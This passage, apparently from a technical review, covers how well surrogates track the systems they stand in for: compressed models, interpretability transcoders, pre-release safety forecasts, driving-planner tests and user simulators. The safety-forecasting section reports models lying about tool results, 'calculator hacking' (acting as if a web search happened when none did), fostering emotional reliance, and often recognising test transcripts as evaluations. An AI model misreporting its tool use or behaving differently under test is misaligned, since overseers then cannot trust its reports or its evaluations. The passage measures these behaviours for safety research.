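The error on the copies' own replies fell by 8% and 12%, but the Qwen model's web-text test would have shown almost none of this drop. Comparing error levels on the two kinds of text doesn't establish that these copies do better on their own text, because web text is a different kind of writing and the Qwen figures for it vary a lot between runs.

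The improvement made little difference to exam scores. Ma and colleagues compared scores before and after the on-policy stage in 27 cases, and only one difference exceeded two standard errors, about what chance would produce. SEED also stayed close to the original without this stage. For Nemotron-3.5-Super, they released the version without on-policy training, and it scored at most 1.2 points below its original on any exam.

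### Copying a random string

A model's average error can be small even when it often fails at one task. Ma and colleagues hid a record containing a random 36-character identifier in thousands of tokens of web text and asked the model to repeat it. For one possible version of SEED, they added a compact code for storing prompts. The untrained code raised the average loss by 0.0103 nats per token, but the model could no longer copy 227 of the 290 identifiers it had copied without the code.

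One wrong token spoils a copied string, just as one wrong digit spoils an account number. Ordinary web text also seldom repeats random strings, so prefixes that require this kind of copying barely affect the average.

Training the copy, even on its own text, does not recover information that its code fails to store. In one of the retrieval tests, a trained version got 18 to 21 of 100 documents wrong, depending on their length, and 12 to 22 wrong after on-policy training. The released version, which has a larger code, got one wrong at each length.

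O'Neill and Reid found a similar failure in their 21.33× version. It solved 74% of GSM8K problems in the main comparison, but it recalled a five-digit number from earlier in the text in at most 20% of trials, while the original recalled it every time.

A fault at a single token can be just as damaging. Another version of SEED ended its answer immediately on 66 of 200 prompts, because the code had garbled one of the tokens that mark the start of a reply. Storing more values exactly reduced these failures to 4 in 800 prompts.

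### Horizon, initial error and on-policy training

| | Looped model, 4× compression | Low-bit models | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, billions of parameters | 1.4 | 0.6–4 | 30–320 |
| Initial error | KL of 0.016 or 0.059, depending on the version | Zero on maths and code after rounding | KL of 0.006–0.039 |
| Length of answers | Up to 2,048 tokens | About 130–3,200 tokens | Limit above 200,000 tokens |
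| Effect of on-policy training | MATH-500 from 0.43 to 0.66 | MATH-500 from 35% to 70% of the original | Little or none on exams |

The copies that wrote the longest answers did best, so length alone doesn't explain the results. Within the other two studies, though, losses were larger on longer answers, as the leave-and-return model predicts for copies that seldom recover.

Average KL doesn't separate the studies either, because the ranges for the looped model and SEED overlap. Felicio's results are a reason not to conclude much from this overlap, since the numbers come from different models and texts.

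A more plausible explanation is where each method introduces its approximation. SEED leaves the weights unchanged, runs every new token through the full network and lets old errors in the recurrent state fade. A low-bit model uses imprecise weights for every token, and the looped model compresses everything it generates, including its own mistakes. SEED's models are also much larger, and larger models may recover better from an unusual prefix. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because none of them tested SEED on a small model or two-bit weights on a large one.

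On-policy training helped most where copies were looping or failing to finish, and did little for copies that already behaved like the original. A large gain from it is therefore evidence that the earlier off-policy score missed a problem with the copy. A small gain is harder to interpret. The copy may have had nothing to repair, like SEED on most exams, or it may have lost information that training can't restore on any choice of prefixes.

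## Replacement models used to explain a network

A copy used to explain a network has to behave like the network and work by the same steps, while a compressed copy only has to behave like it. Researchers usually build an explanatory copy in pieces, training a readable substitute for each layer on the original's internal states and then connecting the substitutes. This adds a second source of distribution shift, because each substitute receives the imperfect outputs of earlier substitutes instead of the original's internal states.

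### Transcoders

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then adds the result of a computation on that token's list alone. MLPs are the hard part to trace because, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), an interpretable feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

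They explored replacing the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input while using only a few features at a time. Feature i has an activation z_i and a vector D_i that it adds to the residual stream. A later feature j reads the stream through its own vector u_j. If both are active, the direct contribution of i to j's input is

$$z_i\,(D_i\cdot u_j).$$

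The dot product depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for every pair of features. But in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that these connections belong to the transcoder. They describe the original network only as far as the transcoder approximates it, and no known bound relates the approximation error to the error in the connections.

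Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model using a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two ways to use the transcoder. One is the full replacement model, which replaces every MLP and leaves attention unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest transcoder, this model's most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts.

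The local replacement model is used to study a single prompt. It reuses the original model's attention patterns on that prompt and corrects the transcoder's error at every layer. Its output is therefore identical to the original's, however inaccurate the transcoder is. The correction works like teacher forcing because each layer receives the true input regardless of earlier errors.

The replacement score is a better measure of how much the features explain. It is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder in an 18-layer model and 0.37 for separate transcoders of the same total size. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence passed through corrections that nobody had interpreted.

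### Errors that pass from layer to layer

Without the corrections, errors can build up because later layers may amplify the errors they receive, and because a transcoder may be less accurate on inputs that the original network never produces.

The first effect can be large on its own. Suppose every transcoder adds an error equal to 5% of the signal, all errors point in the same direction, and each layer multiplies the errors it receives by g. After 18 layers the total error is 25% of the signal if g is 0.8, 90% if g is 1, and 228% if g is 1.1. The second effect would make transcoders in later layers add more than 5%.

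*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) separates these problems with three tests.

| Test | MLPs replaced | Input to each substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer | One | The original's activations |
| Clean-input | All | The original's activations |
| Error-propagating | All | Activations that include earlier errors |

A substitute that exactly reproduced each MLP's computation would score about the same on all three. The gap between the last two shows how much imperfect inputs worsen the score. The paper also trained some transcoders in the error-propagating mode, which is like training a student on its own text, except that errors pass from layer to layer.

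Errors in an image generator can accumulate across the network's layers and also across passes, because the generator runs the network several times and starts each pass from the result of the last. *DifFRACT* (2026) argues that small errors in each block could compound over 16 layers and 4 passes into a substantial change in the image. It therefore replaced all 32 MLPs of the generator FLUX.1[schnell] at once, with no corrections, and compared complete images for 512 prompts.

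### Reconstruction and replacement

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) evaluates substitutes for a network's layers in two ways. Reconstruction is how closely a substitute matches one layer's output, measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a substitute that always outputs the layer's average output. Replacement is how closely the whole model matches the original once the substitutes are in place, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions.

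A substitute for a layer can have low reconstruction error and still break the model, because the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers. The first has a variance of 99 and later layers ignore it, while the second has a variance of 1 and determines the next token. A substitute that reproduces only the first number has an FVU of 0.01 but makes the model useless, while one that reproduces only the second has an FVU of 0.99 but leaves the output unchanged.

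A good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a learned copy can replace the original. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), for example, transcoders for image classifiers typically explained 89–95% of the variance, averaged over layers. The unexplained 5–11% could be harmless or could contain information the classifier needs.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the two measures ranked real substitutes differently. Their alternative to a transcoder keeps the MLP's own neurons but sets all but the few dozen most active to zero. On Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, this alone gave a high KL and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. When they trained a single linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, KL fell below that of the transcoders, but FVU stayed substantially higher than theirs. Adding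 a trained connection from the layer's input improved FVU but not KL.

They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison is not quite even, though, because the linear map was also trained to reduce KL in the full model, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction error alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes the same problem in its own comparison and trains transcoders on KL to control for it. The uneven training weakens the case that neurons are the better units, but not the finding that FVU predicts KL poorly.

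This KL comes from web text, so it includes the shift across layers but not the shift along the text.

### One replaced layer in free running

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, tested the shift in inputs that arises as a model generates text. They replaced a single MLP and kept the original layers below it, so within a step the substitute received no errors from other substitutes. Its own errors could still change the text it received in later steps, because the model generated that text.

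A Mixture of Decoders is a replacement model that has tens of thousands of "experts" and uses only a few for each token. Each expert is a full linear map, whereas a transcoder feature can add only a single vector. At the sparsest settings, its reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller than a transcoder's.

In the free-running test, the original model continued the first four words of each of 512 web texts for 32 tokens. It then did the same with the substitute in place, and the measure was how many continuations were still identical after each number of tokens. The paper calls this test "rather punishing" because small deviations quickly compound.

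In both models tested, the Mixture of Decoders matched the original far more often than transcoders did. The paper prints about the first dozen words of each continuation for the first eight prompts, which gives some idea of the difference.

| Identical openings, out of 8 | Mixture of Decoders | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 4 | 0 |

Like any exact-match test, this one measures when the texts first differ, not how much the difference matters. In the one Pythia opening that the Mixture of Decoders changed, the Department of Homeland Security is responsible for "protecting Americans" rather than "overseeing immigration enforcement", which is an equally sensible continuation. The transcoder switches another opening from an episode of *The Walking Dead* to a video game.

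### The right output from the wrong mechanism

Even a substitute that matches the original on all its training data may work differently inside. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with a network that calculates the absolute value of each of its inputs. It uses two neurons per input,

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of them zero, found almost exactly this solution.

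Olah then made one input, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros elsewhere, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature, absent from the original, that recognised this input and produced the whole answer for it. Training penalises active features, so the transcoder gained by replacing three ordinary features with one memorised feature on this input.

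In a simplified version, the extra feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs, and the ordinary features are inactive near the repeated input. For the repeated input, the extra feature correctly gives 1, 1, 1. If the third input drops to 0.8, the outputs should be 1, 1, 0.8, but the feature gives 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. An error in one input therefore spreads to three outputs, and the inputs in a full replacement model do contain errors.

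The difference is visible even at the repeated input in the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. In the original, each output responds only to its own input, while in the transcoder each output responds to all three inputs. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the memorised feature disappeared. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in a real network, where many features share neurons and blur the Jacobian.

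Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's in Gemma 3 4B and found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. No component with so few active features could reach 1, but the MLP's own most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders in the late layers of the Gemma models. Nearly all of the transcoder's similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The other features alone scored only about 0.05.

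Those other features also tended to change between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had about 256,000 features, only 8% of the features in one had a close match in the other, and these matched features produced about 20% of the activations. The training data therefore do not determine most of the features, much as the system's text does not determine whether a surrogate is stuck or returning.

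### Skipping a step

Olah gives one reason why such divergence should be limited. Two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same algorithm, and a transcoder similarly has to match the original model after every layer. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because a feature in an early layer can directly supply a later layer's output.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, demonstrates the problem in a small network with known weights. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

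$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. Likewise, if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer then calculates ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Its first layer had learned a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that give a positive answer. Each of these features wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. A researcher reading this circuit would conclude that the intermediate results play no part in the answer, although the original network cannot work without them.

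The training objective favours this shortcut because it penalises each active feature but adds very little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. A per-layer transcoder can't use this shortcut because its first-layer features can write only to the first layer's output.

The paper has only preliminary evidence of the same problem in real language models. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but without a known correct circuit this doesn't show which is wrong. In the 18-layer model, paths had an average length of 2.3 through the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 through per-layer transcoders. Shi and colleagues note that shorter paths have fewer chances to meet a correction, so some of the rise in replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61 could come from skipped steps.

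### Is agreement on new inputs enough?

Researchers disagree about what a replacement model has to get right. Some think a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about the network's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. Others also require faithfulness, meaning that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the network, because two different mechanisms can produce the same output for every input. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that uses long multiplication both always give the right answer.

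The network with four inputs shows that this can happen even with fractional inputs that never occurred in training. Consider an idealised lookup table with four features, one for each choice of signs in

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big).$$

Their sum equals the original's answer for every input between −1 and 1. With a = 0.9, b = −0.9, c = 0.8 and d = −0.8, for instance, both give 0.4. No test on inputs in this range could tell the one-step circuit from the two-step one. (The trained transcoder need not have exactly these weights, so it might fail such a test.)

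Changing intermediate results distinguishes the original from the lookup table. If a researcher sets e, f, g and h to zero on inputs that normally give 1, the original's answer changes to 0, but the lookup table still gives 1.

The right test therefore depends on how the replacement will be used, as it does for other surrogates. Someone who only wants to predict outputs can test the replacement on the kinds of input they expect. Someone who plans to edit the network, or to check that it carries out an intermediate calculation, will rely on the explanation in internal states that no ordinary input produces, so they need to test the replacement by intervening on those states.

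### An open model in place of a closed one

Many researchers cannot access the internals of the model they want to explain, so they study an open model and hope the findings carry over. Nobody trained the open model to imitate the closed one, so researchers are only assuming that it can serve as a surrogate.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how far agreement between models' outputs carries over to explanations of those outputs. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, they recorded the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed, to find which sentences each model's answer depended on.

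The measure of agreement was r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median r² across pairs of models was 0.718 for the log-odds, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Models that gave similar answers therefore often differed in which words affected those answers.

Part of the high agreement on log-odds arises because both models usually answer correctly. Suppose two models have log-odds of 5 when the correct answer is yes and −5 when it is no, plus unrelated noise with a variance of 5. The r² between their log-odds is 0.69 over all questions but zero within each group of questions that share a correct answer. Chlenski and colleagues therefore also compared the models separately for each such group.

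| Prompts | r², log-odds | r², effect of deleting a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears within each answer, and it reverses among questions that both models got right. Overall agreement in outputs is therefore a poor measure of how well explanations transfer, but it does not always overstate transfer.

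Similar attention patterns in two models are also almost no evidence that their answers depend on the same sentences. Among the open models, the median r² between models for average attention to each sentence was 0.904, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in how deleting sentences affected another model.

The surrogate's own results can still help show when to trust it. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for picking at random and 63% for picking by word overlap. On the remaining prompts, Qwen was right only 47% of the time. Selecting the prompts where Qwen was most confident in its answer did not improve its accuracy.

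These experiments used fixed prompts with set answers, so neither model had to continue from its own text. Chlenski and colleagues suggest open-ended generation as a next step, which will need new ways to score agreement. They also caution that deleting a sentence can produce an unusual prompt, so some of the disagreement may reflect how the models handle such prompts.

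## Tests on recorded conversations and recorded drives

Companies that run chatbots or test self-driving cars keep logs, which give them plenty of realistic prefixes. But the recordings don't change in response to a new model's output. The next message in a recorded conversation still answers the old chatbot, and the other cars in a recorded drive still follow the paths they took that day.

Testers use logs to estimate a quantity, such as how many replies in 100,000 will contain harassment, or only to rank candidates, such as two planners for a self-driving car. A test can do one of these well and the other badly.

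### Regenerating one reply

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave in ordinary use:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader model label each reply for misbehaviour.
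4. Use the share of replies with a given label as the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

Here the system is the real deployment of the new model, including its users and tools, and the surrogate is the simulation.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 categories, including hate speech and lying about tool results. The team improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, but froze its forecasts before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective.

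One reason to use real conversations is that models can often recognise a test. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of standard evaluation transcripts as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

### Forecasts of direction and rate

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They first asked which method better predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. The comparison covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases.

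| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation therefore did better only on large changes. Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed involved extremism, where the prompts had produced no violations from any model and so predicted no change.

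Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are far more common than others. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The correlation also would not show whether the forecasts were all too high or too low by the same factor, since halving every forecast would leave it unchanged.

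Williams and colleagues also compared the errors of the simulation and the no-change forecast. The simulation had a smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was not smaller. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in only 3 of the other 9. It was useful for detecting changes, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories will change.

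### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues went back after the release and ran the simulation again on prefixes from real GPT-5.4 conversations. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on its own, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

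$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right is the effect of prefix distribution shift. The second is the environment error, which remains even when the prefixes are correct, for example because a search tool behaves differently in the simulation.

The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, a 21-fold difference. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for at least an eightfold error here. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect that the program generating the replies differed from the real product's,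 a problem they have since fixed.

Prefix shift was the smaller problem for most of the largest errors. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of one product, and people might have quite different conversations with a model that has new abilities.

The two errors can also cancel. If the real rate is 40 per 100,000, and the old prefixes double the simulated rate while the environment halves it, the simulated rate is also 40 per 100,000.

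| Simulation | Prefix factor | Environment factor | Forecast per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors present | 2 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Environment repaired | 2 | 1 | 80 |
| Prefixes brought up to date | 1 | 0.5 | 20 |

The first forecast is exactly right by luck, because its two errors cancel, and correcting either one alone makes it worse. Williams and colleagues found partial cancellation like this in their data. So an accurate forecast for one release is weak evidence that the method will be accurate for the next, unless both factors are close to 1.

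Using more recent conversations may reduce the prefix error. Rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. Importance weighting is not a practical alternative, because it would require knowing the probability of each user's messages.

The environment is harder to reproduce when the model is an agent that edits files and sends requests. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then had to pick the real session from a pair. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5%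 of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%. GPT-5.4's simulated misbehaviour rates in this setting were also similar to its real ones, which is more direct evidence that the forecasts can work for agents.

### What one new reply leaves out

The simulation replaces one reply and then stops. In real use, the new model would also have written the earlier replies, and the user would have reacted to them.

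Suppose a new model is warmer than the old one and gradually encourages lonely users to depend on it. In the simulation, the new model would write only the last reply of each conversation, after earlier replies from the old model, and the grader would label only that last reply. GPT-5.4 did encourage emotional reliance three times as often as forecast (32.1 against 10.6 per 100,000 replies). But the old conversations can't explain the whole gap, because no prefix error exceeded about 2.5-fold.

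The run on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives some idea of how much the earlier replies matter, because those conversations include its replies and users' reactions to them. For these releases, the earlier replies had a moderate effect on the rate of bad replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement. Neither result covers what a user does after reading the new reply, or harm that builds up over a conversation in which a grader would not label any single reply as bad.

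Sample size also limits the method. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Levels and rankings can fail separately

Predicting the direction of a change means ranking two models. Two of the forecasts show how this differs from estimating the rate itself. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| | Real rate, older model | Real rate, newer model | Simulated, older | Simulated, newer |
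|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 32.0 | 70.4 | 27.5 | 38.6 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 56.2 | 37.8 |

For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 is little more than half the real rate, but the ranking of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is right. An error that affects both models equally doesn't change their order. For sexual content, the simulated rate for GPT-5.1 is only 6% too high, but the ranking is wrong because the error for GPT-5.2 is much larger and in the opposite direction.

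Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error in the estimated rates rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The test still picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Driving in open and closed loop

Developers of self-driving cars have compared the two kinds of test for longer. A planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path. In an open-loop test, the planner receives recorded camera images and proposes a path, and the tester compares it with the path the human driver took. The next image comes from the recording regardless of what the planner proposed, so this is teacher forcing. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car as the planner directs and generates the next image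 from the car's new position, so this is free running.

Some driving tests fall between measuring error on given prefixes and measuring error on prefixes the model generates. *DriveE2E* (2025) classifies them by what the car sees and who controls the other vehicles. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two widely used benchmarks, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, in similar terms.

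| Test | What the planner sees after its first decision | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | The recorded images | Follow the recording |
| NAVSIM, first version | Nothing, since it plans only once | Follow the recording |
| DriveE2E | Simulated images from the car's new position | Follow the recording |
| Bench2Drive | Simulated images from the car's new position | React to the car |

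### Why prediction error is a poor guide to driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a varied set of networks to steer a car through a simulated town. They measured each network's prediction error on recorded drives and then let it steer. The correlation between prediction error and driving quality was surprisingly weak. A network could drive catastrophically despite a very low prediction error, or well despite a fairly high one.

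One reason is that an average ignores the order of the errors. Suppose two networks are each wrong by one degree at every step. The first alternates between left and right, so the car wobbles slightly around the correct path. The second always steers too far left, so the car leaves the road. Their mean squared errors are equal. Among other measures, Codevilla and colleagues tried adding up the errors over several steps, weighted by speed. At constant speed, ten steps give a total of 0 degrees for the first network and 10 for the second. Driving performance correlated over 60% better with the best of their new measures than with mean squared error.

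The cars carried two extra cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, and errors on those images predicted driving quality better than errors on the forward images alone. The side images probably helped by covering more situations, since they resemble what the forward camera would show after the car had turned off course.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results to check whether the problem persists in newer planners. It compares the displacement error of seven planners, which is the distance between the planned path and the human's, with their closed-loop driving scores. If lower displacement error always meant a higher driving score, the rank correlation would be −1. The correlation calculated from the paper's table is −0.14 (the text gives −0.36), and with only seven planners neither value is statistically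 distinguishable from zero. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes, from a wider survey, that displacement error alone is limited evidence of safe driving.

### Safety-aware scores

Displacement error treats half a metre towards an empty lane the same as half a metre towards a cyclist. NAVSIM instead simulates the planned path for a few seconds among the recorded vehicles and scores what happens:

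$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}.$$

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. The rest of the score is multiplied by NC and DAC, so one serious violation of either can reduce a scene's score to zero, however smooth the path is.

Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the driving score on Bench2Drive for eight planners. Only three of these were among the seven planners used to test displacement error. The two comparisons used different rules to calculate driving scores, so the table lists both.

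| Planner | Displacement error | Driving score, first comparison | Safety-aware score | Driving score, second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 | 88.6 | 73.9 |

Displacement error puts these three in exactly the wrong order, and the safety-aware score puts them in the right one.

With only eight planners, a standard approximation gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the correlation, roughly 0.5 to 0.98. The score ordered 25 of the 28 pairs correctly, but the three wrong pairs were all among the five highest-scoring planners, where the correlation is only 0.6. The score ranked DriveSuprim first, although SparseDriveV2 had a driving score 6 points higher. Repeated runs of the same planner vary by about 5 points, so some of these disagreements may be noise. The score looks more useful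 for eliminating weak planners than for choosing between good ones.

A model's score on recorded drives isn't a reliable estimate of how well it will drive in a closed-loop test. UniAD scored 83.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM, which uses recorded drives, but completed only 16% of the routes in a closed-loop test without an infraction.

SafeDrive had the largest drop in rank, from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, arguing that SafeDrive had the best safety scores and that the closed-loop test penalises slow driving. Their own data make this doubtful, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that overtook it. Wang and colleagues also say that the scoring rules for this comparison report slow driving separately from the driving score.

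### How long the car drives itself

In *NAVSIM* (2024), shortening the closed-loop run from 15 seconds to 4 brought the closed-loop results closer to both displacement-based and safety-aware open-loop scores. Making the other vehicles react had little effect on the correlations, so most of the disagreement in that simulator seems to have come from what happened after the first few seconds, not from how other drivers behaved.

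*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a second stage to the open-loop test. The test scores the planner's first four-second plan, then scores further plans made from synthetic views. The first plan affects which of these views count, so the test includes some of the situations that the planner's own decisions lead to, with little computation. The combined score correlated strongly with scores from eight-second closed-loop runs.

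Some differences between planners can't appear in a replay. *WorkIng* (2026) compared two planners in simulated highway work zones. One got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, while the other committed fewer infractions. Their overall scores differed by only 0.02. In an open-loop test, both would have moved along the route at the speed of the recorded car.

Rankings may be more reliable among similar planners. Wang and colleagues cite research by Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve as planners of one design received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different designs. It may not hold even for individual versions of one network, since the walkers that Block and colleagues trained could differ greatly after a single training update.

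### User simulators on real histories

When a language model simulates a customer, testers can give it the real conversation history before each customer message and compare the message it writes with the real one.

Testing on recorded histories also helps to locate a fault. If a simulated customer behaves oddly at turn 10 of a free run, the cause could be its own mistake at turn 2, an unusual reply from the chatbot or poor judgement at turn 10. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore never fed generated messages into later turns. They told their simulator what kind of message to write at each point, such as a correction or a new request, and it complied at every tested point in 58% of conversations. Each point began from a real history, so this figure doesn't measure how often the simulator could get through a whole conversation unaided.

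*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used this kind of test on conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Up to three times in each conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message, given the real conversation up to that point. Another model rated both the real and the simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The table gives the simulated rating minus the real one.

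| Simulator | Customers who did not buy | Customers who bought | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Told that it may be uninterested or impatient | +0.10 | −0.19 | −0.04 |

With ordinary instructions, the simulator portrayed buyers almost accurately but made non-buyers seem too interested. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of the messages tested, and simulated ones in 13.5%. The extra instruction almost removed the average error, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled. It made the simulated customers less interested in general, and the simulator still couldn't identify who was going to leave.

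This can also distort rankings of sales tactics. After a sales pitch, 45% of real customers were considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer who compared tactics on this simulator would overrate pitching.

Chen expects the error to grow in free running, where the simulator would also have to continue from its own messages, which show too much interest. Chen did not test this.

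### Replay and rollout in a simulated shop

In *USERARENA*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested shopping simulators both ways, using 64,729 recorded sessions from a large online shop. In "replay", the simulator receives the recorded page and predicts the shopper's next action. In "rollout", it chooses every action until the session ends, and a reconstruction of the shop returns the resulting pages.

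A rollout has no recorded next action to compare with, so Zhao and colleagues compare rollouts with recorded sessions as populations. They compare the mix of first decisions after opening a product page, such as going back or adding the item to the cart, and the mix of ways sessions end. For both, they use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table gives results for single sessions.

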